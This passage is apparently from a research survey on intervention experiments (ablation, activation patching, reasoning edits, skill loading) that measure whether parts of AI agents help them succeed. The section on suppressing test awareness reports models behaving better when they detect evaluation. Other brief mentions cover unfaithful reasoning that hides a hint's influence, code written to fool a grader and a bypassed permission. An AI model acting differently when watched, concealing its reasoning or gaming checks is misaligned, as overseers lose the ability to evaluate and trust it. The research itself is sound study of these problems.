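All this shows that agents notice an error and speak, but does speaking help? To find out, the experimenters forced a mismatch, let the sender produce its next message, and changed only the copy that reached the partner. The partner received the real message, silence, or a token that the same sender had produced at the same step of another episode. They did the same after a clean transmission, because a message may be useful even when nothing has gone wrong. If R is the partner's later accuracy about the sender's state, then

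repair value = (R_mismatch, real − R_mismatch, control) − (R_clean, real − R_clean, control)

For a mismatch at step 2, the repair value was 7.5 points with silence as the control (95% interval 2.5 to 12.6) and 7.9 points with the token from another episode (2.9 to 12.9). Both were positive in all ten pairs. A token from another episode can inflate the repair value by misleading the partner, but silence does not indicate a wrong state. The two values are close, which suggests that the benefit comes from the real message.

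The timing of the error matters a great deal:

| Step of the forced mismatch | Rise in the probability of speaking | Repair value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 points | 25.0 points |
| 2 | 16.2 points | 7.9 points |
| 3 | 2.6 points | 1.1 points (interval includes zero) |

The partner usually knows the sender's state by step 3, so a correction adds little and still costs the sender something. The agents seem to have learned to respond mainly when a response is worth making. (The 16.2 points at step 2 come from tests without background noise, while the 23.1 points above include it.)

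Only part of the repair value comes from noticing the error. With background noise, it was 11.1 points for agents with an echo, 5.8 for agents whose echo was always silent and 6.1 for yoked agents, although the last two groups did not react to the mismatch at all. Wu and Xiao attribute the repair value in those two groups to the general value of later communication. Presumably a partner that has received a wrong token gains more than usual from the next message. Subtracting either group's figure from 11.1 leaves about 5 points for the echo, but this estimate is rough because it compares separately trained agents.

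Agents might also repeat their original message after any mismatch, whether or not it is still true. To test this, Wu and Xiao trained five pairs on a version in which an agent's state sometimes changed mid-episode. After a change of state and a mismatch, the senders gave the token for the new state in over 99.9% of the cases that could distinguish the possibilities (four of the five pairs had enough of these to analyse). Without background noise, the partner's accuracy was 38.7 points higher with this update than with silence, and 13.7 points higher than with the outdated message. With noise, the advantage over the outdated message was no longer clearly different from zero.

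The effect on the whole task is much smaller than the repair values suggest. Communication improved accuracy on the partner's state by 54.2 points in agents with an echo, 52.4 in agents with a silent one and 52.5 in yoked agents. It improved accuracy by 52.2 points in agents with unlabelled tokens, which responded to mismatches just as strongly as agents with an ordinary echo. A direct test would take the agents trained with an echo, let noise garble their messages as usual, and show the sender an echo that always matches. The drop in reward, after subtracting the penalty for speaking, would measure how much responding to mismatches helps those agents. The drop is likely to be small, since an error after the first two steps of a ten-step episode hardly matters.

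## Experiments that alter a network's internals

Some parts of a policy never show up as a separate action or message. An agent may form a plan, or remember a sign it passed, long before the plan or memory affects what it does. To test whether such a part is useful, the experimenter has to change the numbers inside the network while it runs.

### Replacing one stored number

Suppose that the prize is behind the left door in 60% of buildings, and that the agent's network stores the arrow's direction as a single number, which is the distance in metres from the corner to the point on the far wall that the agent will walk to. Each door is 1 metre wide. The left door is centred at 2 metres and the right door at 4, so the network stores 2 after a left arrow and 4 after a right one, and the agent always finds the prize. After the network computes this number, the experimenter overwrites it and lets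 the rest of the network continue from the new value.

| Method | New value | Success rate | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0% | 100 points |
| Mean ablation | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 | 0% | 100 points |
| Resample ablation | The number from another building, drawn at random | 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% | 48 points |
| Optimal ablation | The best constant, here 2 | 60% | 40 points |

Replacing the number with zero sends the agent into the corner, and replacing it with the mean sends the agent into the wall between the doors. A number from another building always sends it to a door, but often the wrong one. Li and Janson's optimal ablation, which uses the best constant, sends it to the left door every time. The remaining 40 points measure how much the arrow's information helps, because an agent without that information could still always go left. The search for the best constant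 should use different episodes from the final test, or some of the chosen constant's score will be due to luck.

In *activation patching*, the experimenter chooses the other run deliberately. Take two runs that differ only in the arrow. If we copy the 4 from the run with a right arrow into the run with a left arrow, the agent walks to the right door, which shows that this number carries the arrow's direction to the agent's choice. We can also patch in the opposite spirit, to repair a run. Suppose the arrow is blank, the network stores 2 by default, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time. Copying in the number from a matching run with a visible arrow raises this to 100%. Researchers often report the share of the loss that a patch recovers:

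(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here the share is (100 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 1, so this number is enough to restore the agent's performance.

In this example, the stored number determines the whole episode. Most studies of network internals measure something much closer to the intervention, such as the probability of the next word or move, and it can be hard to tell how such a change affects performance on the task. Suppose a language-model agent has to pick the right one of two names 50 times. The network gives each name a score called a logit. If the right name's logit is higher by d, the network gives that name a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 98.2% for d = 4. An ablation that halves d lowers this to 88.1%. If the agent always takes the likelier name, it still makes no mistakes, so the contrast in task success is zero. If it draws names according to their probabilities,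 its chance of getting all 50 right falls from 40% to 0.2%.

### The cheese channels of a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels whose positive values marked the position of the cheese.

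They then resampled the channels. While the network processed maze A, they replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from maze B. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. The experimenters checked the network's most likely move at the square where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed that move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in maze B, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

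As a control, they resampled 11 other channels chosen at random. This time they measured the average change in move probabilities over all the free squares of 30 mazes:

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The changes were small, presumably because most squares are in corridors where the cheese hardly matters. Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese moved. But about two thirds of their effect was there even when the cheese hadn't moved, so they probably carry other information too. Mini and colleagues also suggest that they may have picked out channels that affect the moves more than most.

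Setting a single activation in one of these channels to a large positive value often made the agent walk to the matching part of the maze. To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the shortest route to a target square and calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along it:

(π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, editing one channel gave an average probability of 0.647 for each move along the route, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. These are per-move probabilities, not success rates. If every move on a 20-step route had a probability of 0.695, the agent would follow the route without deviating in only 0.07% of runs. It might still arrive nearly every time, because it can pause, or take a wrong step and come back.

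They also tried to remove the cheese from the network's view. They computed a "cheese vector", the activations with cheese in the maze minus the activations without it, and subtracted it as the network ran. At the deciding square, this made the network much less likely to move towards the cheese. In several mazes, it had the same effect as taking the cheese away. Adding the vector did not make the network more likely to move towards the cheese.

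All these results concern the network's moves, but its reward comes from reaching the cheese. For a do-contrast, an experimenter could resample the 11 channels at every step and count how often the agent still reached the cheese. The unaltered network reached it about 71% of the time in the mazes that Mini and colleagues used to study the choice between cheese and corner. Resampling might lower that rate only modestly, because real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of their edits did, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking it. The channels may matter even less in the training mazes, where an agent that heads for the corner gets most of the way to the cheese anyway.

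### Writing a plan into a Sokoban agent

The experiments in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* come closer to measuring success at the task. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a careless push can make the level impossible to finish. Each of the three layers in the agent's network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. The experimenters trained probes to predict from these numbers the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never".

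A probe of this kind has a direction wₖ in the network's activations for each possible answer k. To write an answer into the plan, the experimenters added that direction to the activations g of the square:

g′ = g + wₖ

They first used levels that had a short route and a long route, and in which the agent normally takes the short one. They added "never" to the squares of the short route and the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

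| Route and direction added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, from the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, from the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe's directions did far better than random ones, but the random results varied widely. For the agent's route in layer 3, the five sets of random directions averaged 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must have diverted the agent in more than half the levels. An experimenter who tried only one set might have concluded that random directions do nothing, or that they work nearly as well as the probe's. The 200 levels of each type also came from only 25 designs, rotated and reflected.

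Multiplying the added direction by a small factor hardly changed the agent's plan, while a large factor made the agent follow the intended route less often, probably because its activations were then unlike any it had produced in training. Editing more squares of the long route made the intervention work better when the factor was small and worse when it was large.

A successful intervention here makes the agent play worse by sending it on a longer route, which takes more steps. The agent solves the level either way, so the contrast in levels solved is zero.

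In a second experiment, the experimenters tried to make the agent play better. They used levels where one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box has its target at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box straight onto its target, it blocks the corridor and can't finish. The unaltered agent made this mistake in all 200 levels. The experimenters then added a direction for stepping into the corridor, a direction for pushing the first box out of the way, or both. With suitable strengths and layers, the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed. In layer 2, the direction for stepping into the corridor worked very well, but the direction for pushing the box did no better than a random one.

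The experiment measures whether the agent solves the level, which is the right outcome for a do-contrast. But the experimenters knew the solution and wrote part of it into the network, so the contrast measures how much the agent gains from a better plan than its own. It doesn't measure how much the agent's own plans help. The agent also solved none of these levels without intervention, so no intervention could have lowered its score.

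Giving the agent time has a similar effect. When the experimenters made it stand still for up to five steps at the start while its network kept computing, it solved the vast majority of the corridor levels. In a related set of levels, it solved at least half of those with a 2-square corridor without waiting, but needed to wait three steps to solve at least half of those with a 14-square corridor. Probes showed its planned path growing back from the far end of the corridor during the wait. So extra computation at the start improves the agent's play on these levels, and the agent seems to use it for planning.

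An experimenter could measure how much planning helps in ordinary play by replacing the plan on every square with uninformative values at every step of the episode. A control condition would remove random directions of the same size. If the agent solved 95% of levels when intact, 90% without the random directions and 40% without the plan, about 50 of the 55 percentage points lost would be due to removing the plan itself.

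### Injecting a memory

In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) intervened on an agent's memory. Their agent crosses random mazes on a 10 × 10 grid and sees only the squares next to it. Whenever it reaches the goal, the experimenters return it to the start without resetting its memory, a list of 128 numbers. On later trips through the same maze, it takes shorter routes.

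Li and Liu looked for combinations of the 128 numbers that varied together with the shape of the agent's path. They found between five and ten strong ones, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9, and treated these as the critical dimensions. They then measured how many steps the agent took to settle on a successful route:

- In normal runs, the most common figure was around 250 steps.
- When they injected the memory from a run along the best route, it fell to around 50.
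- When they injected that memory but randomised everything except the critical dimensions, it stayed at around 50.
- When they injected it but randomised the critical dimensions, it returned to around 250.

The useful part of the injected memory was therefore in the critical dimensions. The two randomised arms make a good comparison because the arm that scrambled far more of the memory did less harm. The outcome is also closely related to task performance, since an agent that settles sooner wastes fewer steps.

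Li and Liu describe the last result as a collapse in performance, but the agent only lost the benefit of the injection and returned to its normal speed. They also write that disturbing the critical dimensions doubles the path length and halves the success rate. That would be better evidence that the agent normally depends on those dimensions, but their histograms show only how long the agent took to settle.

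It is also unclear whether the injected memory held the layout of this particular maze or put the agent into a state in which it stops exploring and heads for the goal. A yoked control, in which the experimenter injects a memory from an equally good run through a different maze, could distinguish these possibilities. If the agent still settled within 50 steps, knowledge of the layout could not be the explanation.

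### Circuits and backups in language models

Much of the work on language models goes back to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. Some heads detect that John's name appears twice, others steer the network away from it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. They mainly measured the difference between the two names' logits. When they removed the name movers, that difference fell surprisingly little, because other heads started copying the name instead.

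In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a larger model. When they removed one attention layer, a later layer often made up for part of the loss. This happened even though the developers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for the network to learn to cope with missing parts.

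Because of this self-repair, a component has two different effects. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the right name, and when the experimenter removes it, later layers add 1.4 more than before. Its direct effect is 2, but the logit falls by only 0.6. A do-contrast measures the consequences of the 0.6. That is the right basis for deciding whether to delete the head, but it understates how much the head contributes when everything is working. (The algebra of components that duplicate each other applies here too.)

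In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Part of it came not from backups but from a step that rescales the activations to a standard size. If one contribution disappears, this step enlarges the others, even if none of them does a similar job. Researchers now broadly accept that self-repair happens, but they don't yet know how much of it reflects real duplication.

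Researchers also disagree about how to score circuits. They usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how well the circuit still reproduces the full model's behaviour. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that these scores can change a lot with seemingly minor details of the ablation. They argue that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to do. If we replace the other components with their averages over similar sentences about Mary and John, the averages still carry the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to determine which name. If we set those components to zero instead, the circuit also has to supply the information that a name comes next.

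Later methods have reduced this problem but not removed it. Optimal ablation avoids replacement values that do needless damage, but it still measures something different from resampling. Li and Subramani compare a circuit's score with those of random sets of components and of circuits for other tasks, which provides a baseline if the ablation is the same throughout. Scores from studies that use different ablations remain hard to compare.

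### When a patch uses a pathway the network doesn't

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction in the activations, instead of a whole component, to isolate a single piece of information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can give misleading results.

Take two activations, x and y. The first is +1 when the arrow points left and −1 when it points right, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is 0 in every natural run, but if it rose to 1, the agent would turn left. In normal runs, neither has anything to do with the agent's choice of door. Now patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, from a run with a left arrow into a run with a right arrow:

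- The left-arrow run is at (1, 0), and its component along v is 1/√2.
- The right-arrow run is at (−1, 0), and its component along v is −1/√2.
- To replace the second component with the first, we add √2 × v = (1, 1).
- The patched state is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second activation is now 1, so the agent turns left. The patch has taken information from an activation that has no effect and used it to switch on the second one, which is normally inactive. This makes it look, wrongly, as though we have found the direction that carries the arrow's information to the choice.

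In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition is too broad, because sensible explanations can also count as illusions under it. They also argue that the illusions found in practice came from how the experimenters trained and evaluated their patches. The tests by Liu and Chen described earlier suggest that the risk depends on the model and on how the experimenter finds the intervention.

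An experimenter testing usefulness can often avoid the problem by ablating the whole component. In the example, setting both activations to their averages would leave the agent's success rate unchanged, which correctly indicates that neither is useful.

### Suppressing the awareness of being tested

AI companies have begun to use these methods to evaluate new models. A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, which would make its results too favourable. One way to check for this is to find the internal representation associated with being tested, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves differently.

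Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes an experiment of this kind, with honeypot scenarios (situations that tempt a model to misbehave) and longer simulated conversations. Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. That model's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior" when the experimenters inhibited these representations. The model became more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, while its results on other evaluations changed little.

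This has the same form as a do-contrast, but the outcome is the model's conduct, so it doesn't show whether awareness of being tested helps the model write better code or answer more questions. An experimenter could find out by running ordinary tasks in both arms. That would also show whether the suppression makes the model less capable in general, which could change its conduct for reasons unrelated to testing.

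According to thezvi, the intervention reduced how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test, but had much less effect on its unstated awareness. If so, the modest increases may understate the effect of awareness. For example, if the intervention removed awareness in only 40% of conversations and had no other effect on behaviour, an overall increase of 2 points would mean an increase of 5 points in the conversations where it worked.

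Anthropic gives two interpretations of the result. The model may be more likely to take part in misuse in the real world than in tests. Or the thought that a request might be a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also protect against real misuse. As thezvi remarks, this should be testable. For example, an experimenter could measure how often the model refuses harmful requests from real users, with and without the representation suppressed. If the model usually refuses them but stops doing so under suppression, the second interpretation would be more plausible. The experiment would also need a control that suppresses random directions of the same size, since the Sokoban results show how much an arbitrary change can do.

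### Can we predict the result by reading the activations?

Interventions take time, so it would be convenient to predict their results by inspecting the network. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested at Anthropic whether information from inside a network would help someone predict the effects of editing its prompts. They did not alter the networks themselves.

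CHIVE is a system that automatically tests explanations for a model's unexpected behaviour. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigator model looks for unexpected behaviour in them. An investigator agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one. A separate judge assesses how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. In one case, the model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameters had misleading names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

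In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions, it could also make five requests to a tool that reads the activations of the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into a list of features. All three had helped in earlier exercises where investigators looked for what was unusual about a specially trained model.

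None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for two models under study, three families of predictor models, and various attempts to get more out of the tools. The tools did sometimes help. In the coding example, one tool's output indicated that the model was probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the misleading names. But in other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor.

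Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the tools almost never indicated whether the feature of the prompt caused the behaviour, or the reverse. The tools usually described both, but the predictor could already see both in the transcript. Probes have a similar limitation, since finding information in a network with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it.

The measured results are also somewhat noisy. If a behaviour occurs in half of 30 responses before an edit and half of 30 afterwards, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±25 points. Samples this small can reliably detect only large effects. Random errors in these results would make all the predictors look less accurate and could hide a small advantage provided by the tools.

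Karvonen and colleagues also caution against applying the result too widely. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Anthropic's system cards more often cover complicated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, and the tools may be better at detecting what accompanies it. Claims in the cards also tend to be about what a model believed at the time, not what it would have done otherwise. In this study, anyone could have found the right answer by running the edit, but researchers mostly use the tools when they have no such check.

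Karvonen and colleagues still value the tools, because nothing else gives evidence about a model's internal states. But they point out that claims about beliefs often imply something about causes. If a system card reports that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission, readers will assume the model wouldn't have bypassed it otherwise. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations, and add that a clean test is often hard to design.

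Training two Qwen models on the results of these experiments worked better. Each model learned to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and both improved substantially on cases they had not trained on. These cases included prompts with a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, where the model had to predict whether it would answer differently without the hint. Such predictions could help an experimenter choose which of thousands of possible edits to test first.

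## Switching reasoning, tools and skills on and off in language-model agents

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an experimenter can edit that reasoning as ordinary text. Removing a search engine or a file of instructions is just as easy. Interpreting the results is harder, because the model decides when to use these things.

### Editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) helped establish the method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a model reason through multiple-choice questions, then cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake, reworded it or replaced it with a row of dots, and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. The answer changed often on some sets of questions and hardly ever on others. The dots were a sham control that gave the model the same room for extra computation without any content,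 and they did not improve accuracy.

Editing the reasoning can change many answers even when the reasoning isn't useful, just as the randomly pointing arrow changed the agent's choices without helping it. Lanham and colleagues found little correlation, across sets of questions, between how much reasoning improved accuracy and how often cutting the reasoning short changed the answer.

More recent *reasoning models* learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before a separate, visible answer. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma et al., 2025) replaced this chain of thought with a short statement that the thinking was finished, so that the model went straight to its solution. On a set of competition problems with a limit of 700 tokens (word fragments), the model scored 51.3 without the long reasoning and 28.9 with it. Under such a tight limit, a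 long chain of thought may not have room to finish. The visible solution also contains worked steps, so the experiment measures the effect of the extra reasoning rather than of all written reasoning.

The choice of edit matters as much here as it does for activations. In the simulated household described earlier, inserting a plausible wrong argument did far more damage than removing the reasoning. Feng and colleagues deleted abandoned lines of reasoning and found that parts of a chain can do harm even when the whole chain helps.

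Some influences on a model's answer never appear in its written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted hints in questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Editing only the written reasoning would often leave the hint's influence in place, so testing the hint requires removing it from the question.

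### Available, swapped or forced

A *tool* is a program that a model can call. A *skill* is a file of instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached. In many systems, the prompt always includes each skill's name and a short description, but it includes the full text only after the model opens the file.

Suppose an office agent has a skill for reading tables in government reports. Zhang separates several comparisons that could all pass for a test of the skill's value:

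- The experimenter installs the skill in one arm and not in the other. The difference in success shows whether to install it.
- The experimenter gives both arms a skill, but in different versions, or changes the search program that picks skills for the agent. The difference shows which version is better, though both may be worse than none.
- At a chosen moment in the run, the experimenter loads the skill's text in one arm and withholds it in the other, whatever the agent would have done. The same continuation policy then finishes both runs.

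Only forced loading tests the agent's decision to open the skill. Suppose that loading the text raises the success rate by 20 points when the agent would have opened the skill, and lowers the rate by 5 points when the agent would have left it closed. The agent is then choosing well. If the two effects were swapped, the agent would open the skill only when doing so is harmful, so installing the skill would probably lower the success rate, even though the text would help at other moments.

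The availability effect also includes any effect that a skill's description has by itself. Zhang gives an example in which the descriptions improve every task and the full texts are useless, so installing the skills helps but opening one makes no difference.

Loading a skill also takes up tokens and time. With Q_Y for expected success and Q_C for expected cost from state s onwards, Zhang defines the net value of loading as

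v(s) = [Q_Y(s, load) − Q_Y(s, abstain)] − λ [Q_C(s, load) − Q_C(s, abstain)]

where λ sets how much success a unit of cost is worth. If loading adds 0.1 to the success rate and 0.2 to the weighted cost, its net value is −0.1. Zhang describes a system called SkillApt that tries to estimate such values from matched runs with and without a skill. It loaded a skill on 31.5% of tasks and reached an accuracy of 0.838, the same as a system that always loaded the top-ranked skill. On the other tasks, loading apparently brought no net gain.

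### What skills add and what they cost

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest availability test so far, *SkillsBench*. They collected 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and wet-lab science, each with skills that people had written or selected for it. They ran 18 combinations of model and surrounding software three times per task, with and without the skills. The average success rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics, where models presumably know the procedures already.

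This is strong evidence that good skills can help, but the 16.6-point average probably overstates the gain on an ordinary task, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks that showed no measurable difference between the conditions. They also acknowledge that they had no control with irrelevant text of the same length, so the average doesn't separate the effect of a skill's content from the effect of adding text.

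The agents were also tested with skills they had written themselves. Three combinations scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with these than with no skills, while the supplied skills raised the same three by 18.2 to 24.8 points. So merely having a skill to read doesn't produce the gain. But the self-written skills aren't a clean sham control, because writing them took effort away from solving the task, and the agents sometimes never found the files they had written.

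On 13 of the 87 tasks, the average result was worse with skills. The largest drop was 7.4 points, which is 4 successes out of the 54 runs in each arm. Chance could easily produce a few drops of that size among 87 tasks, so it isn't clear that the skills harmed any particular task. (Figures from different papers on this benchmark may not be comparable either. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the present 87 tasks share only 79 with an earlier set of 86, and some of the shared tasks have changed.)

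Skills that help individually can interfere with each other. Zhang describes a study by Song and Wei that started from 38 task-model pairs in which every skill had helped. When they enlarged the library to 202 skills, the success rate fell by 21 points. The main reason seems to be that the agents opened the right skills less often.

An agent can also use its budget in other ways. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, tested three modules that learn from earlier tasks as an agent works through a series of websites. AWM writes down workflows that succeeded, ASI turns sequences of clicks into reusable programs, and ReasoningBank stores lessons from successes and failures. In this comparison, mentioned earlier, the plain agent got 15 steps instead of 10 and saw pages without duplicate text.

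The table gives results for the model Gemini 3 Flash, averaged over 655 tasks and three runs.

| Agent | Success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 steps | 41.4% | 73,000 |
| Plain, 15 steps | 45.4% | 83,000 |
| Plain, 15 steps, duplicates removed | 44.8% | 74,000 |
| AWM, 10 steps | 39.3% | 99,000 |
| ASI, 10 steps | 41.0% | 107,000 |
| ReasoningBank, 10 steps | 39.3% | 83,000 |

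The five extra steps raised the success rate by about 4 points, and removing duplicates mostly saved tokens. Hajimiri and colleagues conclude that the gains from such modules often disappear when a plain agent gets a similar budget. With this model, though, the plain agent did slightly better on average than all three modules even at 10 steps. AWM did better on one site, a discussion forum, where it succeeded on 47.5% of tasks against 45.3% for the plain agent at 10 steps, but the plain agent caught up at 15 steps.

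The modules use tokens twice, once to produce the advice and again whenever the agent rereads it. Some of them also break easily. A program written by ASI identifies buttons by numbers that can change when the page updates, so its second click may hit the wrong element. The results don't rule out a benefit on other kinds of tasks, because most of these tasks are self-contained, and a memory is more useful when later tasks depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones.

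### Counting only the runs that used a skill

An availability test includes tasks on which the agent never opened a skill, and these dilute the measured effect. Comparing the tasks on which it did open one with the remaining tasks would reintroduce confounding by difficulty.

In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) measured how misleading this can be. They gave 17 language models a search tool that returned up to three skills at a time from a small library. They ran each task once with the tool and once without it, using the same random seed. They could then compare a model's success rate on the tasks where it had retrieved a skill with its success rate on the other tasks, and with its success rate on the same tasks without the tool.

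| Model and tasks | Compared with other tasks | Compared with the same tasks, no tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite, Python (MBPP+) | +6.2 points | −15.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Python (MBPP+) | +31.6 | −9.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics (Math500) | +14.2 | −39.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, Python (HumanEval+) | −7.0 | +15.5 |

The two differences had opposite signs in 14 of 39 cases (13 models on each of three samples of MBPP+ tasks). The paired comparison was less favourable in 10 of those 14. Some figures are based on few tasks, because models were included with as few as ten tasks that had a retrieved skill.

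The paired comparison removes differences in difficulty between tasks, but it still selects runs by something that happened during them, which can make a useless module appear to help. Zhang gives an example in which all tasks are alike, the module is useless, and every run succeeds or fails on the toss of a fair coin. The agent opens the module exactly when the coin has come up heads, which means success. (The module might be a formatting guide that the agent consults once it has the answer.) We pair each run in which the agent opened the module with a separate run without the module. The runs with the module succeed 100% of the time and the runs without it succeed 50% of the time, so the module appears to add 50 percentage points.

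If both runs in each pair depend on the same toss, the partners also succeed every time, and the difference is zero. The size of the error therefore depends on how the runs in each pair are coupled.

To see this in general, let Y₁ and Y₀ be the outcomes of a run with the module and its partner without it, and let R₁ = 1 if the agent opens the module. For a task x, let μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) be the average success rates with and without the module over many runs. Then

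E[Y₁ − Y₀ | R₁ = 1] = E[μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) | R₁ = 1] + E[Y₁ − μ₁(x) | R₁ = 1] − E[Y₀ − μ₀(x) | R₁ = 1]

The part with μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) is the real effect of having the module available, weighted toward tasks where the agent tends to open it. The part with Y₁ − μ₁(x) measures how lucky the selected runs were for their tasks, and the part with Y₀ − μ₀(x) measures the same for their partners. In the coin example, the real effect is 0 and the selected runs were lucky by 0.5. With separate coins, their partners were lucky by 0, so the total is 0.5. With a shared coin, their partners were also lucky by 0.5, so the total is 0.

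The error can also go the other way if an agent looks for help when it is in trouble. Suppose half of all runs start badly and succeed 20% of the time, while the rest succeed 80% of the time. The agent searches in 60% of the bad runs and 20% of the good ones, and the search tool has no effect. Runs with a search succeed 35% of the time and their independent partners 50%, so the tool appears to lower success by 15 points. Runs without a search succeed 60% of the time, so the tool's absence appears to raise success by 10 points. The agent searches in 40% of runs, so the average over all runs is 0.4 × (−15) + 0.6 × 10 = 0, which is the correct effect.

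An apparent loss of 15 points is close to what Cho and Park found for Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite, but selection may not have caused their result. If a model searches before it has written any code, little can have gone wrong yet. Sharing a seed may also cancel part of the error, but the two prompts differ, so we don't know how similar the random variation was within each pair. Cho and Park say that their measure depends on the protocol and is not an unbiased causal effect.

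They also varied what the search returned. For Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite, the paired difference was −17.9 points with the real skills, −15.4 with irrelevant skills, −17.2 with deliberately misleading skills and −5.0 with filler text. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the differences were −15.9, −15.1, −9.1 and −10.2, in the same order. The real skills therefore did no better than irrelevant ones. Either any returned text distracted the models, or the models tended to search in runs that were going to fail. Another language model examined the cases where a success had turned into a failure, and most often found no sign that the answer had used the skill.

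It is better to choose the relevant tasks in advance. The experimenter can run the agent several times with the module, note which tasks usually lead it to search, and then compare fresh runs with and without the module on those tasks. This gives the effect of having the module available on tasks where the agent tends to use it. To measure the effect of opening the module, the experimenter has to control whether the agent opens it.

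### Tasks that flip from success to failure

A module can produce a small average gain by helping on a few tasks, or by helping on many and harming nearly as many. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) distinguished these cases by counting the tasks that changed in each direction. They ran three agents on 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks, without skills and with each of three skill libraries. Across 4,374 pairs of runs with and without a library, the libraries turned 553 failures into successes (12.6%) and 324 successes into failures (7.4%), a net gain of 5.2 points.

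As with the useless component earlier, this count is not the share of tasks harmed. Tank and Nama ran each task only once per condition, and even with a helpful library, a task can succeed without it and fail with it by chance. If the runs are independent, the probability of this is μ₀(1 − μ₁), so a task whose success rate rises from 60% to 80% will still flip from success to failure in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of pairs of runs.

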